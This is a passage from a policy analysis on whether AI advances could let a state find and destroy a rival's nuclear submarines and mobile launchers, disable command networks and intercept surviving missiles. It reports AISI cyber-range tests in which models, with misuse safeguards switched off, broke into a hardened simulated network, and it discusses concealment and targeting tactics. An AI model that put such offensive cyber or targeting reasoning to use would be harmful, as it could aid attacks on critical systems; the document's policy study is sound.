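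Lieber and Press make the most detailed public case that an attacker could find mobile launchers. They modelled an American-led search for a small force of North Korean launchers that stay in hardened shelters in peacetime and partly disperse in a conflict. They mapped the country's roads, calculated which stretches a satellite could see past the mountains, and counted how often satellites would pass in a useful position. A satellite up to 1,500 km to the side of the peninsula could see 90 per cent of the roads on average, and a typical radar satellite made about 2.5 such passes a day. If the United States and its allies pooled their military and intelligence radar satellites, about 20 in all, the gap between passes could be as short as 24 minutes.

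They also placed four large surveillance drones 80 km outside North Korea, at 60,000 feet. These could watch 54 per cent of the roads continuously, which would push the launchers into the north-central part of the country. Stealthy drones and hidden ground sensors could then concentrate on that area.

Lieber and Press don't claim that satellites and drones solve the problem of finding mobile launchers. A crew that knows the satellites' orbits can move between shelters when none is overhead, an enemy can attack the satellites, and mountains permanently hide some roads. North Korea is also a favourable case for an attacker. China has about 80 times its area and much better air defences, so drones outside its borders would see little of the interior. The result is more worrying for other small nuclear powers than for China or Russia.

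People who doubt that mobile launchers can be found usually cite the 1991 Gulf War. American aircraft flew roughly 1,000 sorties over six weeks looking for about 30 Iraqi Scud launchers. Iraq fired 88 missiles, and the United States couldn't confirm that it had destroyed a single launcher, even though it controlled the air. The Iraqis shortened their launch preparations, stayed off the radio and put out decoys.

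Glaser and Fetter point out that China's launchers would be easier to find in some ways than Iraq's Scud launchers were in 1991. The Scud launcher looked like an ordinary truck on radar and could hide under a highway overpass. China's DF-31A missile alone is ten times as heavy as a Scud. American crews located Scud launchers many times, but not precisely enough for the weapons they had, and a nuclear weapon would need less precision. The United States also hadn't looked for Iraqi hiding places in advance, but it has presumably spent years looking for Chinese ones.

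They still expect China to win this contest if its missiles leave garrison with their warheads early in a crisis, and if its crews avoid detection and can fire from places they haven't prepared. The last condition matters because China's prepared launch sites have a distinctive loop for turning the vehicle round, and private analysts have already identified many of these sites in commercial satellite photographs.

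In a published reply, Green and Long accused Glaser and Fetter of the "fallacy of the last move" because they considered how China could counter American sensors but not how the United States could respond. For example, a wide-area radar could direct other sensors to a suspected launcher, and sensors that measure many wavelengths of light might distinguish a real launcher from a decoy. The objection is fair, but Green and Long acknowledge that it doesn't settle which side would be ahead after several rounds of countermeasures.

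Chinese scholars have been less confident than Glaser and Fetter about China's forces. Li (2007), in *Tracking Chinese Strategic Mobile Missiles*, concluded that the earlier DF-31 was not guaranteed to survive against an arsenal as big as America's, but doubted that a planned American radar system could track it persistently if China took fairly simple precautions. Wu (2020), in *Living with Uncertainty*, used a simplified model of a nuclear exchange to test whether China could have retaliated against the Soviet Union in 1984 and the United States in 2000 and 2010, and found retaliation "far from assured" in all three cases. Wu infers that China has a very low standard for effective deterrence and considers a fair chance of retaliation enough. If so, an AI advance that made China's launchers somewhat easier to find might alarm Beijing less than American strategists would expect. However,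 China has built hundreds of silos since 2010, which suggests that it now wants more assurance that it could retaliate.

### Radar satellites and their price

Continuous tracking requires many satellites, because a satellite in low orbit soon passes over the horizon. The US Defense Department's 2002 review of nuclear policy called for the ability to track mobile targets from when they leave garrison until they return. Space Radar, the programme meant to provide this, never produced a working system, and Congress concluded in 2005 that a useful one would cost too much. Trajectory Magazine's *DoD Seeks Better Mobile Target Intel* describes how the Pentagon started again about a decade later with a plan for several layers of satellites linked to aircraft.

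Glaser and Fetter put the cost of covering the areas of China where mobile missiles deploy at $100 billion or more, and thought it unlikely to fall much. *Hide and Seek*, MacDonald's 2021 doctoral thesis at MIT, simulates different satellite constellations, models the attacker's uncertainty about each launcher's position, and assigns weapons from real arsenals to cover the resulting areas. MacDonald finds that the attacker needs at least 50 radar satellites, at a total cost of a few hundred billion dollars, and concludes that such systems are unlikely to upset deterrence because cheap countermeasures can defeat them.

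Pimpale is more optimistic about the satellites and writes that either superpower could build a constellation to track trucks across an entire country today, without help from AI. The United States is developing moving-target satellites to replace JSTARS, a radar aircraft that could tell tanks from trucks, and Pimpale says the first launches are planned for 2028. The number of satellites and their resolution are secret, though continuous coverage is a stated goal. China has published less. Pimpale thinks it is working on the same capability and will probably have it around the same time, but this is a guess about a secretive programme.

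The two views of cost may be compatible. A few hundred billion dollars for more than 50 satellites is billions of dollars each, but small satellites have become far cheaper. Glaser and Fetter noted that some companies were already building and launching shoebox-sized camera satellites for about $100,000 each. A radar satellite needs much more power than a camera satellite, so its price won't fall as far. AI could lower the price by speeding up design and manufacture, but Pimpale expects only a marginal gain from that.

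A large constellation is hard to hide, so a pledge might cap the number of radar satellites. Pimpale suggests a way round such a cap. SpaceX's Starlink satellites already cover most of the Earth and can receive weak signals, but they can't send strong radar pulses. The United States might secretly add that ability to a later generation, or send the pulses from elsewhere and use the existing satellites to pick up the echoes. China could try the same with its planned Qianfan network. Nobody has shown publicly that either idea would work well enough to follow a truck.

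### Nets, decoys and faster trucks

The defender's simplest response is to drive only when no satellite is overhead. This gets harder as the gaps between satellite passes shrink, and Pimpale notes that the attacker could add dummy satellites that crews would also have to hide from. Russia and China also route many patrols through mountains, which cast radar shadows. A camera satellite can photograph a valley from directly above, but only by day and in clear weather.

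A metal net over a road blocks radar if its holes are small enough, just as the mesh in a microwave oven door blocks microwaves. Cloth on top of the net blocks cameras. Nets have already been strung over roads in Ukraine as protection from drones, and Pimpale thinks a state could cover its patrol routes within months. Nets on public roads would interfere with phones and satellite navigation, so Pimpale expects a few hundred miles of netting on remote government land instead.

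Three hundred miles (480 km) of netting may be too little, because a net hides a launcher but doesn't protect it from blast. Using the same lethal radius of 4 km, each weapon covers about 8 km of road, so roughly 60 weapons could destroy all the launchers under the netting, however many there were. If China put all 132 there, the attacker would need fewer than one weapon for every two launchers. Netting protects launchers well only if it extends over thousands of kilometres, or if the launchers can leave it unobserved.

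An attacker could also try to find a launcher under the net by its exhaust. One type of lidar fires lasers at two close wavelengths, one of which a particular gas absorbs, and compares the reflections. The planned MERLIN satellite is designed to measure methane this way. Detecting one truck's fumes from orbit would take much stronger lasers and better sensors, and Pimpale thinks AI research could help solve this problem. The defender could respond by running the trucks on electric rails, or by sealing the tunnels and filtering the air. Both are expensive, and the result would resemble the shelters the United States planned for its MX missile in the 1980s and then abandoned.

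Decoys work against every sensor that can't detect what is inside a truck. A convincing decoy needs crews and fuel because it has to drive around with an escort, as a real launcher does, but it can draw as many warheads as a real one. Jamming is less reliable because a transmitter that jams a radar also reveals its own position, so the defender would need decoy jammers as well. Radio silence also helps. Glaser and Fetter cite evidence that the United States had some success locating Soviet mobile missiles from their signals during the Cold War, and suggest that China could use land lines or very short transmissions.

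Moving faster is the countermeasure whose effect is easiest to calculate. If a launcher travels at 60 km an hour instead of 40, the number of weapons needed to barrage everywhere it could have reached in half an hour rises from 25 to 57 in open country, but only from five to eight on a single road. In a war, the defender could also shoot down satellites and move its launchers through the resulting gap in coverage, a step Lalwani called provocative and unlikely in peacetime.

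Few of these measures require advanced AI, so a state that gave it up could still use them, but it would be hard to know when to start. Nets take months to put up, and Pimpale argues that an attacker would gain most from a tracking system the defender didn't know about. A state that can't tell whether it is already being tracked may build more missiles. *The Hunt for Mobile Missiles* (2020), from the American foreign policy institute FPRI, says the hunt could cause an arms race in this way, and reports that the United States, China and Russia are all sharply increasing their spending on finding mobile missiles.

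## How AI could help disable command systems and stop surviving missiles

An attacker that misses some submarines or launchers could still try to stop their crews from receiving the order to fire, or try to shoot down the missiles they launch. AI already breaks into ordinary company networks quickly and cheaply, but nuclear command systems are much harder targets. AI's main contribution to missile defence might be to make interceptors cheaper, though they would have to become very cheap to make a difference.

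### From warning to launch

Nuclear command, control and communications (NC3) systems vary a lot between states and remain opaque, as Su, Wan and colleagues (2025) point out in *Pragmatic Approaches to Governance at the Artificial Intelligence–Nuclear Nexus*. The American system is the best documented. *On the Precipice*, Hays's (2026) study for the Federation of American Scientists, traces an order through that system from start to finish.

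Satellites detect the heat of a missile launch, then radars in places such as Alaska, Greenland and England pick up the missiles. Officers hold a series of conferences to judge whether the attack is real. The president chooses a response from prepared options and proves his identity with a code. The Pentagon's command centre turns the decision into a short encrypted message and sends it by several routes at once, including aircraft that trail long antennas to reach submerged submarines. Crews check the message against sealed codes, and two people must agree before a launch. All this may have to happen within 15 to 30 minutes, or within only a few minutes if the missiles come from a nearby submarine.

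| Step | What could break it | What protects it |
|---|---|---|
| Warning | Attacks on satellites or radars; false or missing data | Two independent kinds of sensor |
| Assessment | Conflicting reports; lack of time | Staged conferences; human judgement |
| Decision | Death or isolation of the leaders | Alternate and airborne command posts |
| Order | Jamming, cyber disruption or physical damage | Several separate message routes |
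| Receipt | Missing messages, or ones the crew can't verify | Sealed codes; in some states, pre-arranged orders |

The backup routes make the chain hard to break because an attacker has to block all of them. If there are five and the attacker has a 90 per cent chance of blocking each, the chance of blocking all five is only 59 per cent. That assumes the routes fail independently, which they may not. Many American command sites cluster around Washington and Colorado Springs, so one attack could damage several. The airborne command posts need airfields and refuelling aircraft. General John Hyten, a former head of US Strategic Command, called the large warning satellites "big, fat, juicy targets".

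Isolation and old technology also help protect command systems. An attacker can't simply reach a closed network over the internet, and much of the American system still runs on analogue equipment that modern hacking tools weren't built for. But this protection is shrinking. Hays finds new weaknesses where old equipment connects to digital components, and the United States is now replacing much of that equipment.

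Killing the leaders may not prevent retaliation either. If the ground command centres are destroyed, a senior officer on an American airborne command post can direct nuclear operations under classified procedures, and airborne crews can launch the land-based missiles. Hays found no public evidence that American submarines carry anything like Britain's letters of last resort. Smaller nuclear powers presumably have fewer backups, and those that store warheads separately need more messages to get through before they can fire.

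Deceiving a warning system is risky for the attacker because false data might cause the launch the attacker is trying to prevent. In 1983 the Soviet Union's partly automated Oko system malfunctioned and reported incoming American missiles. Pimpale thinks outright hacking of launch-on-warning systems is unlikely, but that attackers could use flaws found by AI to confuse these systems, delay them or make their operators trust them less. A few minutes of doubt could be enough if the incoming missiles take only ten minutes to arrive.

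### What AI cyber tests show

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, tests models on "cyber ranges", simulated networks that a model must break into and work its way through. In April 2026 a model completed a range for the first time, carrying out a 32-step attack on a small, weakly defended company network. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (1 December 2026) reports that two OpenAI models solved a much harder range, Zero Energy, in every completed run without human help. Zero Energy simulates a company network with stronger security and no deliberately planted way in.

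*GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the institute spent five months building the range with a security firm, and that Britain's National Cyber Security Centre reviewed the design. GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 runs, at a median of 15.4 hours and $168. Its predecessor, GPT-6 Astra, succeeded in all 11 runs that finished, at 42.6 hours and $429. The older GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. The two successful models formed hypotheses, ran experiments and built or repaired their own tools, which the institute hadn't seen on its ranges before.

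The conditions favoured the models because AISI had switched off their safeguards against misuse, nobody was defending the network, and a setup error gave the models more initial access than intended. Results on real products were more mixed. *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, by Irregular, a company that evaluates AI models for security risks, reports that GPT-6 Astra solved 39 per cent of the "Hard" challenges on real software and hardware, up from 17 per cent for GPT-5.6 Sol. Neither model solved any challenges in the top category, "Elite".

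OpenAI rates GPT-6.2 Astra as "Critical" for cyber capability, and AISI says its results support that rating. OpenAI calls a model Critical if it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many hardened, real-world critical systems without human intervention, or if it can plan and carry out novel attacks on hardened targets given only a high-level goal. A nuclear command network is a hardened target, but a model could meet this definition without being able to break into one.

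Zero Energy doesn't test the hardest parts of an attack on NC3. A model on the range starts with some access to the network, but getting any access to an isolated military system may be most of the work. The range also presumably resembles networks that models have read about in training, while much of NC3 is secret, unusual or decades old. A model can easily retry an attack on the range, but a state planning a disarming strike would need its attack to work the first time, at a chosen minute and on every important route. It couldn't rehearse on the real system without risking discovery.

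Still, the result should worry anyone who relies on expert review to certify that a network is safe. The designers of Zero Energy did not intentionally leave a way in, but the models found one. NC3 also depends on contractors, suppliers and newer digital equipment that may be more like a company network than a missile silo is. A state could use the same models to find and fix its own flaws first. A state that had given up frontier AI would have to do this with weaker models or human experts, while its rival searched with the best models.

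### Intrusions that nobody can rule out

Unlike a satellite constellation, hidden access to a rival's command network may leave nothing for outsiders to see. It is useful only while it stays hidden, because the rival would close it if the leading state admitted to having it.

It is also hard for a state to tell whether an intruder in its command network is spying or preparing an attack. States have a legitimate reason to spy, since they want to know whether a rival is about to launch, but an intruder that can read messages has already done much of the work needed to block them. Hays's scenario of a nuclear crisis opens with months of cyberattacks that include mapping weaknesses in NC3. A government that discovered such mapping might treat it as ordinary espionage in quiet times, but might conclude that a first strike was close if missiles were leaving their garrisons. Even an intruder with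 no interest in nuclear weapons can cause this alarm. The United States' most protected communications satellites, for example, carry nuclear orders but mostly handle conventional military traffic.

Neither side can therefore prove that a promise not to interfere with NC3 is being kept. If the forgoing state searches its networks and finds nothing, an intruder may still be hidden there. The leading state could open some of its cyber units to inspectors, but they couldn't know whether they had seen everything, and no intelligence agency would willingly show them much. The forgoing state could let the leading state's experts check its networks, but this would show them how those networks are laid out.

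AI also makes a clean inspection less reassuring. A network that was clean today would probably be safe for some time if breaking in took a large team several years, but not if a model could do it in a day. Nobody has shown publicly that a model can break into a nuclear command system that quickly, but the forgoing state would have to guess what its rival's unreleased models can do.

Su and colleagues note that AI could give even states without nuclear weapons new ways to disrupt an adversary's systems, so the forgoing state might mistake a third country's intrusion for a broken promise by the leading state. A promise by the leading state to keep humans in charge of its own launches wouldn't help, because the forgoing state worries about whether its own orders will get through.

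### What a shield adds to a first strike

A rough calculation shows how much missile defence lowers the standard for a first strike. Suppose a state has 400 warheads, an attacker destroys a fraction *k* of them before launch, and the attacker's defence stops a fraction *d* of the rest. The number that arrive is

400 × (1 − *k*) × (1 − *d*)

If the attacker is willing to absorb two warheads on average (few governments would be), the requirements are as follows.

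| Share of surviving warheads the defence stops | Warheads that can survive the first strike | Share the first strike must destroy |
|---|---|---|
| None | 2 | 99.5% |
| 50% | 4 | 99% |
| 80% | 10 | 97.5% |
| 95% | 40 | 90% |

Even in the last row, the attacker has little margin for missing a submarine. One British submarine carries about 40 warheads on patrol, but a Russian one can carry around 100. The share stopped would also fall sharply once the surviving missiles outnumbered the interceptors that could reach them.

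Disabling NC3 would make surviving missiles easier to intercept, because crews cut off from their commanders might fire late and a few at a time instead of in one large salvo. Strategists call this a "ragged retaliation". *Golden Dome Is Technologically and Financially Infeasible* (Lamb and Grego, 2026) lists it among the smaller attacks that some American experts want to defend against.

### Golden Dome so far

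In January 2025 President Trump ordered a defence against missile attacks of every kind, including those by rivals as large as Russia and China. The plan for the resulting programme, Golden Dome, is more modest so far. The programme's head, General Michael Guetlein, gave the first public details in September 2026, according to the Arms Control Association's *Golden Dome to Defend Against Decapitation, Rogue Attacks* (2026). By 2028 the programme is meant to link existing systems to defend against a surprise strike on American leaders or an attack by a "rogue" state. A second stage, due by 2035, would add new technologies such as directed energy.

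Guetlein puts the cost at $185 billion over ten years. The Congressional Budget Office estimated $1.2 trillion over 20 years for a system that fully carried out Trump's order, and says the Pentagon has refused to brief it on the design. The Republican Senate majority leader indicated in September that the extra $18 billion requested for 2027 was unlikely to come through.

Space-based interceptors, the most ambitious part, have passed only ground tests. Twelve contractors had cleared the first of four milestones by August 2026, and flight tests begin in 2027. To pass the second milestone, a company has to launch an interceptor to a chosen point in space, which is much easier than hitting a missile.

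The existing defence against long-range missiles has about 44 interceptors in Alaska and California, which have hit their targets in a little over half of their tests since 1999. If each interceptor has a 55 per cent chance of a hit and the operators fire four at every warhead, they can engage 11 warheads, with a 96 per cent chance of stopping each one but only about a 63 per cent chance of stopping all 11. Decoys or a design fault that affected every interceptor would make the odds worse.

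Lamb and Grego write that the United States has spent over $500 billion on missile defences in about 70 years without showing that any of them could stop even one missile under the conditions of a nuclear attack. They see no prospect of stopping a major Russian or Chinese attack in the foreseeable future. They don't expect the ground-based system to defend reliably against more than a small number of missiles with simple countermeasures in the next 15 years. They cite estimates that North Korea may soon be able to launch 20 intercontinental missiles, and that a limited strike by Russia or China might involve a dozen missiles with 60 warheads.

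### Could interceptors become cheaper than missiles?

Pimpale argues that an AI leader could afford tens of thousands of interceptors in orbit, similar to Brilliant Pebbles, an American plan from the 1980s that failed because of its cost. Much of the spending in aerospace goes to white-collar work. At two American launch companies, research and development takes 28 to 48 per cent of spending, and sales and administration another 21 to 22 per cent. A star tracker, which tells a satellite which way it is facing, can cost over $100,000 even though its parts may cost only a few thousand, and most of the difference pays for design and testing. Military products cost more still because they require extra paperwork and staff with security clearances. Pimpale expects AI to do much of this work and cut the cost of military hardware about tenfold by the mid-2030s.

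Albon (2025), in *Golden Dome costs driven by interceptors, not launch, analysts say*, reports that most of Golden Dome's cost comes from the interceptors themselves, which Pimpale expects AI to make cheaper. The common objection that launching so many interceptors would cost too much therefore looks weak.

The size of the saving is harder to defend. Pimpale's example of a $100,000 interceptor against a $1 million missile assumes a hundredfold cut from $10 million, but Pimpale forecasts only a tenfold cut, which would make the interceptor cost as much as the missile. Even a tenfold cut would be hard to achieve. If AI did all the research, sales and administration at those two companies for free, their costs would fall only two- or threefold. The rest of the saving would have to come from manufacturing and suppliers.

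A bigger problem is that the example compares one interceptor with one missile. An interceptor in orbit is meant to hit a missile while its engine is still burning, before it releases its warheads and decoys. The engine burns for only a few minutes, so an interceptor has to be close by at launch, when most of the constellation will be elsewhere. *There's Not Enough Money in the World for Trump's Golden Dome* (Wilkins, 2026) cites an American Physical Society estimate that stopping one modern solid-fuel missile could take at least 1,600 interceptors in orbit.

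If 1,600 interceptors are spread evenly at an altitude of about 300 km, each has to cover a circle with a radius of roughly 335 km. Doubling that radius would cut the number needed to 400, because the area each interceptor covers grows with the square of the radius. AI could extend the reach a little by recognising a launch and choosing a target faster, which would leave the interceptor more time to fly. The other side could respond with missiles that burn for a shorter time.

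Wilkins multiplies 1,600 interceptors per missile by some 750 Russian and Chinese missiles to get 1.2 million interceptors. This is too pessimistic, because the same constellation can deal separately with missiles launched far apart or at different times. Multiplying is reasonable for missiles launched together from one place, which is how a submarine might fire. Sixteen missiles from a single Russian submarine would require 25,600 interceptors. The largest constellation in a study by the American Enterprise Institute, a think tank, had 85,400 interceptors and could cost as much as $6 trillion.

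At Pimpale's price of $100,000 each, 1,600 interceptors cost $160 million. A real intercontinental missile costs far more than $1 million, probably tens of millions, but adding one would still cost less than countering it. If a first strike destroys 95 per cent of the missiles, however, the attacker needs only a twentieth as many interceptors, or about $8 million worth for each missile the other side originally built. Countering a missile could then cost less than building one. So Pimpale's argument works best for a state that can already find and destroy nearly all of the other side's nuclear forces, including its submarines.

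## Whether these advances add up to a disarming strike

To disarm a nuclear-armed rival, an attacker would need its submarine hunting, launcher hunting and missile defence all to work at once, because great success at one may not make up for failure at another. It would also have to succeed on the first attempt, against an opponent working hard to prevent it.

### The odds of destroying every submarine

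Suppose an attacker has a 95 per cent chance of destroying each missile submarine, independently of the others. The chance of destroying them all is 0.95 raised to the power of the number of submarines, or about 74 per cent for six and 60 per cent for ten.

| Chance of destroying each submarine | Chance of destroying all six | Chance of destroying all ten |
|---|---|---|
| 95% | 74% | 60% |
| 99% | 94% | 90% |
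| 99.8% | 99% | 98% |

To be 99 per cent sure of destroying all six submarines, the attacker could have no more than about a 1 in 600 chance of failing against each one. Six is the size of China's whole fleet, and some of those submarines are usually in port, where they are much easier to hit. The UK may have only one at sea, so an attacker with a 95 per cent chance of destroying that submarine would have the same chance of destroying everything the UK has on patrol.

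Mobile launchers are more numerous, so the odds of destroying all of them are worse. An attacker with a 99 per cent chance of destroying each of China's 132 launchers for intercontinental missiles would destroy all of them only 27 per cent of the time. On average, though, just one or two would survive, and a modest missile defence might stop the missiles they fired.

Missile defence and attacks on command networks give the attacker further chances to prevent retaliation, because a surviving submarine can retaliate only if its crew has a valid order and its missiles get through. In the example of six submarines, where the attacker has a 95 per cent chance of destroying each, there is a 26 per cent chance that at least one survives. If the attacker also had a 50 per cent chance of keeping the order from the survivors, and a 50 per cent chance of intercepting everything they fired, the chance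 of retaliation from the submarines would drop below 7 per cent. Both 50 per cent figures are generous to the attacker, since cutting communications may only delay an order, and one submarine can fire more warheads than the present American defence could engage.

### When one breakthrough exposes the whole fleet

The multiplication assumes that each submarine's survival is independent of the others', which may be badly wrong. A new way of detecting submarines would probably work against every boat of the same design in similar waters. Suppose a new sensor has a 95 per cent chance of working, and the attacker destroys all six submarines if it works and none if it doesn't. Each submarine still faces a 95 per cent chance of destruction, but the chance of destroying all six rises from 74 to 95 per cent.

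Failure would also be much worse for the attacker. A failed attack that relied on a single shared sensor would leave all six submarines, rather than the one that usually survives when the odds are independent. A decoy that fools the sensor in one place will probably fool it elsewhere.

The truth presumably lies somewhere between these cases. If an attacker has a 95 per cent chance of destroying each of six submarines, its chance of destroying all six is between 70 and 95 per cent, however the odds are linked. The chance of destroying the whole fleet cannot be higher than the chance of destroying its best-hidden submarine.

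*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) gives a formula for how valuable victory must be before a first strike looks worthwhile:

V = (I + (1 − π)D) / π

Here V is the value of a successful strike to the attacker, I is the cost of mounting it, π is the chance that it prevents retaliation, and D is the damage from retaliation if it fails. If I is negligible, a leader with a 75 per cent chance of success needs V to be at least a third of D to justify a strike. That threshold falls to about 5 per cent of D when the chance of success is 95 per cent, and to about 1 per cent when it is 99 per cent. When π is already high, a small increase therefore makes a strike much more tempting.

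Even so, if retaliation would kill ten million people, a 1 per cent chance of it amounts to 100,000 expected deaths. The formula also assumes that the alternative to striking is peace. A leader who expected the rival to fire first might accept a much higher chance of retaliation.

### The case that deterrence will hold

The political scientist James Fearon doubts that anyone could know π. In his chapter of *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025), he argues that a disarming strike would depend on thousands of uncertain steps by people and machines, with no way to test them all together. Air traffic systems are also complex, but their operators see every day whether they work. Planners of a nuclear attack would have to rely on simulations, whose assumptions nobody can check against a real attack. If a plan had 1,000 essential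 steps and each was 99.99 per cent reliable, it would still fail about one time in ten. A real plan would have backups for many steps, but planners would be guessing how reliable the backups were too.

Fearon also complains that debates about AGI resemble Calvinball, a comic-strip game whose players make up the rules as they go along, because for every obstacle someone can imagine an AI that overcomes it. He suggests some limits that would bind any AI. For example, if a commander tosses a coin in private to choose a patrol route, no AI could predict the result, however intelligent it was.

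A threatened state could also stop relying on its existing forces. Russia is developing Poseidon, a nuclear-powered torpedo with a very long range, apparently in part because of American missile defence. Fearon mentions hiding weapons on the seabed or smuggling them into the rival's cities, and passes on a colleague's suggestion that missile submarines could patrol Lake Superior, Lake Baikal or Lake Qinghai, where enemy submarines couldn't follow. With options like these, a large, determined state seems unlikely to stay disarmed for long. Some would also make peacetime much more dangerous, since a rival that discovered a smuggled bomb might well treat it as the start of a war.

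Edward Geist, a researcher at RAND, goes further in his 2023 book *Deterrence Under Uncertainty*, arguing that more data won't reveal every hidden weapon. *More Data Is Not the Answer* (Lin 2025) explains his two reasons. The first is that some of the data will be wrong, perhaps because the enemy planted it, and an analyst needs a theory of what to ignore, which the data alone can't supply. The second, from computer science, is that many different arrangements of enemy forces could explain the same sensor readings, and in the worst case the computing needed to find the right one grows faster than anyone can add computers.

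Lin admires the book but points out that the second argument applies only to the worst case. Typical cases may be manageable, and a computer can often find a nearly optimal answer much faster than the best one. This is more useful to an ordinary commander, who may win a battle by finding most of an enemy's tanks, than to someone planning a disarming strike, because a single missed submarine out of six could still fire. The defender can also use decoys to make the problem harder. Winter-Levy told 80,000 Hours that he wasn't sure he would go as far as Geist on computing limits, though he agrees that the technical problems are very hard.

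Past forecasts of battlefield transparency are a further reason for caution. Lin recalls that in 1996 the head of the US Air Force expected that it would become possible to track and target "anything that moves on the surface of the earth" in the first quarter of the 21st century. That period has ended, and mobile launchers are still hard to find.

Geist thinks AI may help states hide their weapons more than it helps rivals find them. He imagines "fog-of-war machines", which Karadeniz (2025), in *Deterrence under Uncertainty*, describes as deception systems that combine AI-generated fakes, false signals and tricks against radar. Perry World House's *Exploring the Implications of Military Artificial Intelligence for Deterrence* contrasts this view with that of Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, who fear that AI could enable a disarming strike. Yet Hendrycks and colleagues include Geist's machines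 in their own list of possible superweapons, because a state could also use one to conceal its intentions. Both uses seem plausible. If only one side has frontier AI, it will probably have the better fog-of-war machine, and the other will have to hide its weapons with cruder tricks.

### The case that an AI lead could break it

Pimpale agrees that a disarming strike is an enormous task, but argues that cost, not physics, has prevented it. A state with a large AI lead could afford several military megaprojects at once, and some would serve more than one purpose. For example, the same radar satellites could search for both submarine wakes and mobile launchers. This is a serious answer to the arithmetic above, because cheaper engineering could raise all the separate odds together. It does less to answer Fearon, since making a system cheaper doesn't make it easier to test against a real enemy.

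Pimpale also expects AI to weaken the nuclear taboo, the moral revulsion that has helped deter leaders from using nuclear weapons. Cold War missiles were inaccurate, so they carried large warheads that would have spread lethal fallout. Missiles accurate to within a few metres could use much smaller ones, and Pimpale estimates that a disarming strike might then kill tens of thousands of people instead of millions. But small warheads work only if the attacker knows almost exactly where the targets are. An attacker who had lost track of a launcher and had to bombard the countryside around it would need many large warheads, and more people would die.

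More broadly, Hendrycks and colleagues describe superintelligence, meaning AI vastly better than people at nearly all intellectual tasks, as a way to speed up all future military innovation. They include "unknown unknowns" among the weapons it might produce. Fearon cites their paper and Leopold Aschenbrenner's *Situational Awareness* (2024) as examples of the common claim that AGI could matter as much as the nuclear revolution. It is hard to argue for or against a weapon that nobody has thought of. The possibility is a reason to avoid complete confidence in deterrence, but a government can't use it to predict which weapon to expect or when.

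Winter-Levy doubts that technical superiority would bring the political control that Hendrycks has written about, and points out that the United States lost to much weaker opponents in Vietnam and Afghanistan. The comparison is limited because those wars show how hard it is to govern a hostile country, whereas a state that had disarmed a nuclear rival could make demands without occupying its territory.

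Rose Gottemoeller, who negotiated New START for the United States, expects the danger to be more evenly shared. In *The Standstill Conundrum* (Gottemoeller, 2021), she predicts that better sensors and data analysis will make the retaliatory forces of the United States, Russia, China, the UK and France vulnerable at about the same time, "20 or 25 years hence" (2041 to 2046). An extra missile would then add little, because rivals could target it at once. She nonetheless calls a perfectly timed disarming strike far-fetched and suggests that equal vulnerability might be stable.

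Gottemoeller's forecast depends on all these states staying in the technological race. She expects "risky asymmetries" only during the transition, while some states are ahead of others. If one state gave up frontier AI, the asymmetry could last much longer.

### Whether defenders can adapt in time

Much of the disagreement is about timing. Winter-Levy told 80,000 Hours that the critical question is whether AI progress turns into military advantage faster than threatened states can adapt. If it does, there will be windows of vulnerability.

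In *Preserving Security in a World with Powerful AI*, a paper from the Los Alamos nuclear weapons laboratory, Generous, Cook and Pruet (2025) argue that such windows are likely. Defence planners have assumed that science advances slowly enough for new weapons to stay useful for decades. Construction of the first American Columbia-class missile submarine formally began in 2020 and is due to finish in 2031, and the class is meant to serve until late this century. Even a modest change to a warhead typically takes a decade. But AI has already predicted protein structures with an accuracy that researchers would not have reached until the 2070s at the earlier rate of progress.

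AI can also make long-shot research cheap. A small team of experts might spend a year and a million dollars on one promising idea for breaking a code. Generous and colleagues estimate that AI agents could generate and test a thousand new algorithms in minutes for a few hundred dollars. They say the same approach could suit any problem whose solutions are easy to check, including finding new ways to identify undersea vehicles. That example is doubtful, because a computer can check a code-breaking algorithm in seconds, but checking a submarine detector eventually requires trying a sensor on a real submarine across a large area of sea. A navy can use its own submarines for this, though they may not sound or move like the enemy's.

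A window lasts roughly as long as the defender takes to notice the threat and respond to it, minus the time the attacker takes to put the new system into service. The table shows three cases with illustrative times.

| Attacker's advance | Time to field it | Time before the defender notices | Defender's response | Window |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New satellites | 2 years | None | Nets and decoys, 1 year | None |
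| New satellites | 2 years | None | New submarines, 7 years | 5 years |
| Better software for existing sensors | 3 months | 2 years | Nets and decoys, 1 year | 2 years 9 months |

A navy can change patrol areas, retreat to protected waters or deploy decoys long before it can replace its submarines, so slow submarine construction is decisive only if these quicker measures fail. Lin adds that a defender can test such measures against its own forces, which it knows much better than the attacker does. The defender may find it harder to notice an advance in software than to respond to it.

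The attacker faces delays as well. Fearon notes that even a brilliant design has to be built in factories, and that an armed force must make thousands of further decisions before it can use the result. Winter-Levy expects testing, new doctrine and political hesitation to slow a state down even if the technology changes overnight. He also thinks that even the American success in tracking Soviet submarines during the Cold War never came close to making a disarming strike possible.

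Generous and colleagues doubt that modifying present systems will always be enough, and recommend preparing many different ways to retaliate. A varied force is less likely to fail all at once, because a sensor that exposes every submarine does not help an attacker find bombers or hidden cruise missiles. They acknowledge that preparing so many options could also invite an arms race.

A disarming strike on Russia, China or the United States looks very unlikely while all three keep up with one another. The estimates are much less reassuring for a small nuclear power, or for a state that stays out of frontier AI for decades while a rival develops it.

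### What each side believes

Lalwani asked listeners of 80,000 Hours to imagine telling a president that an AI system had located all of China's nuclear weapons with 100 per cent certainty. The president would have to believe that the system had identified every decoy, and then launch hundreds or thousands of nuclear weapons based on that belief. Analysts could count the submarines leaving port and check whether the system was tracking the same number, but they might not know whether one of the tracks was a decoy.

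A leader could also trust the system too much. Horowitz (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability*, describes a common pattern in which people overrate a new technology during an early "hype period" and later underrate it, which he calls a "trust gap". Experience usually brings expectations closer to the truth. Leaders would get very little relevant experience with a system for planning a disarming strike, so their overconfidence could persist until the attack itself.

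A state that fears a disarming strike needs much less evidence to act than a state considering one. If Chinese planners thought there was a 10 per cent chance that the United States could disarm China, they would have good reason to build more missiles, but an American president with the same estimate would have no sensible reason to attack. China would therefore have cause for alarm even if both governments agreed on the facts. Gottemoeller writes that the United States has prepared for almost 70 years to face a disarming strike without knowing how real the danger was.

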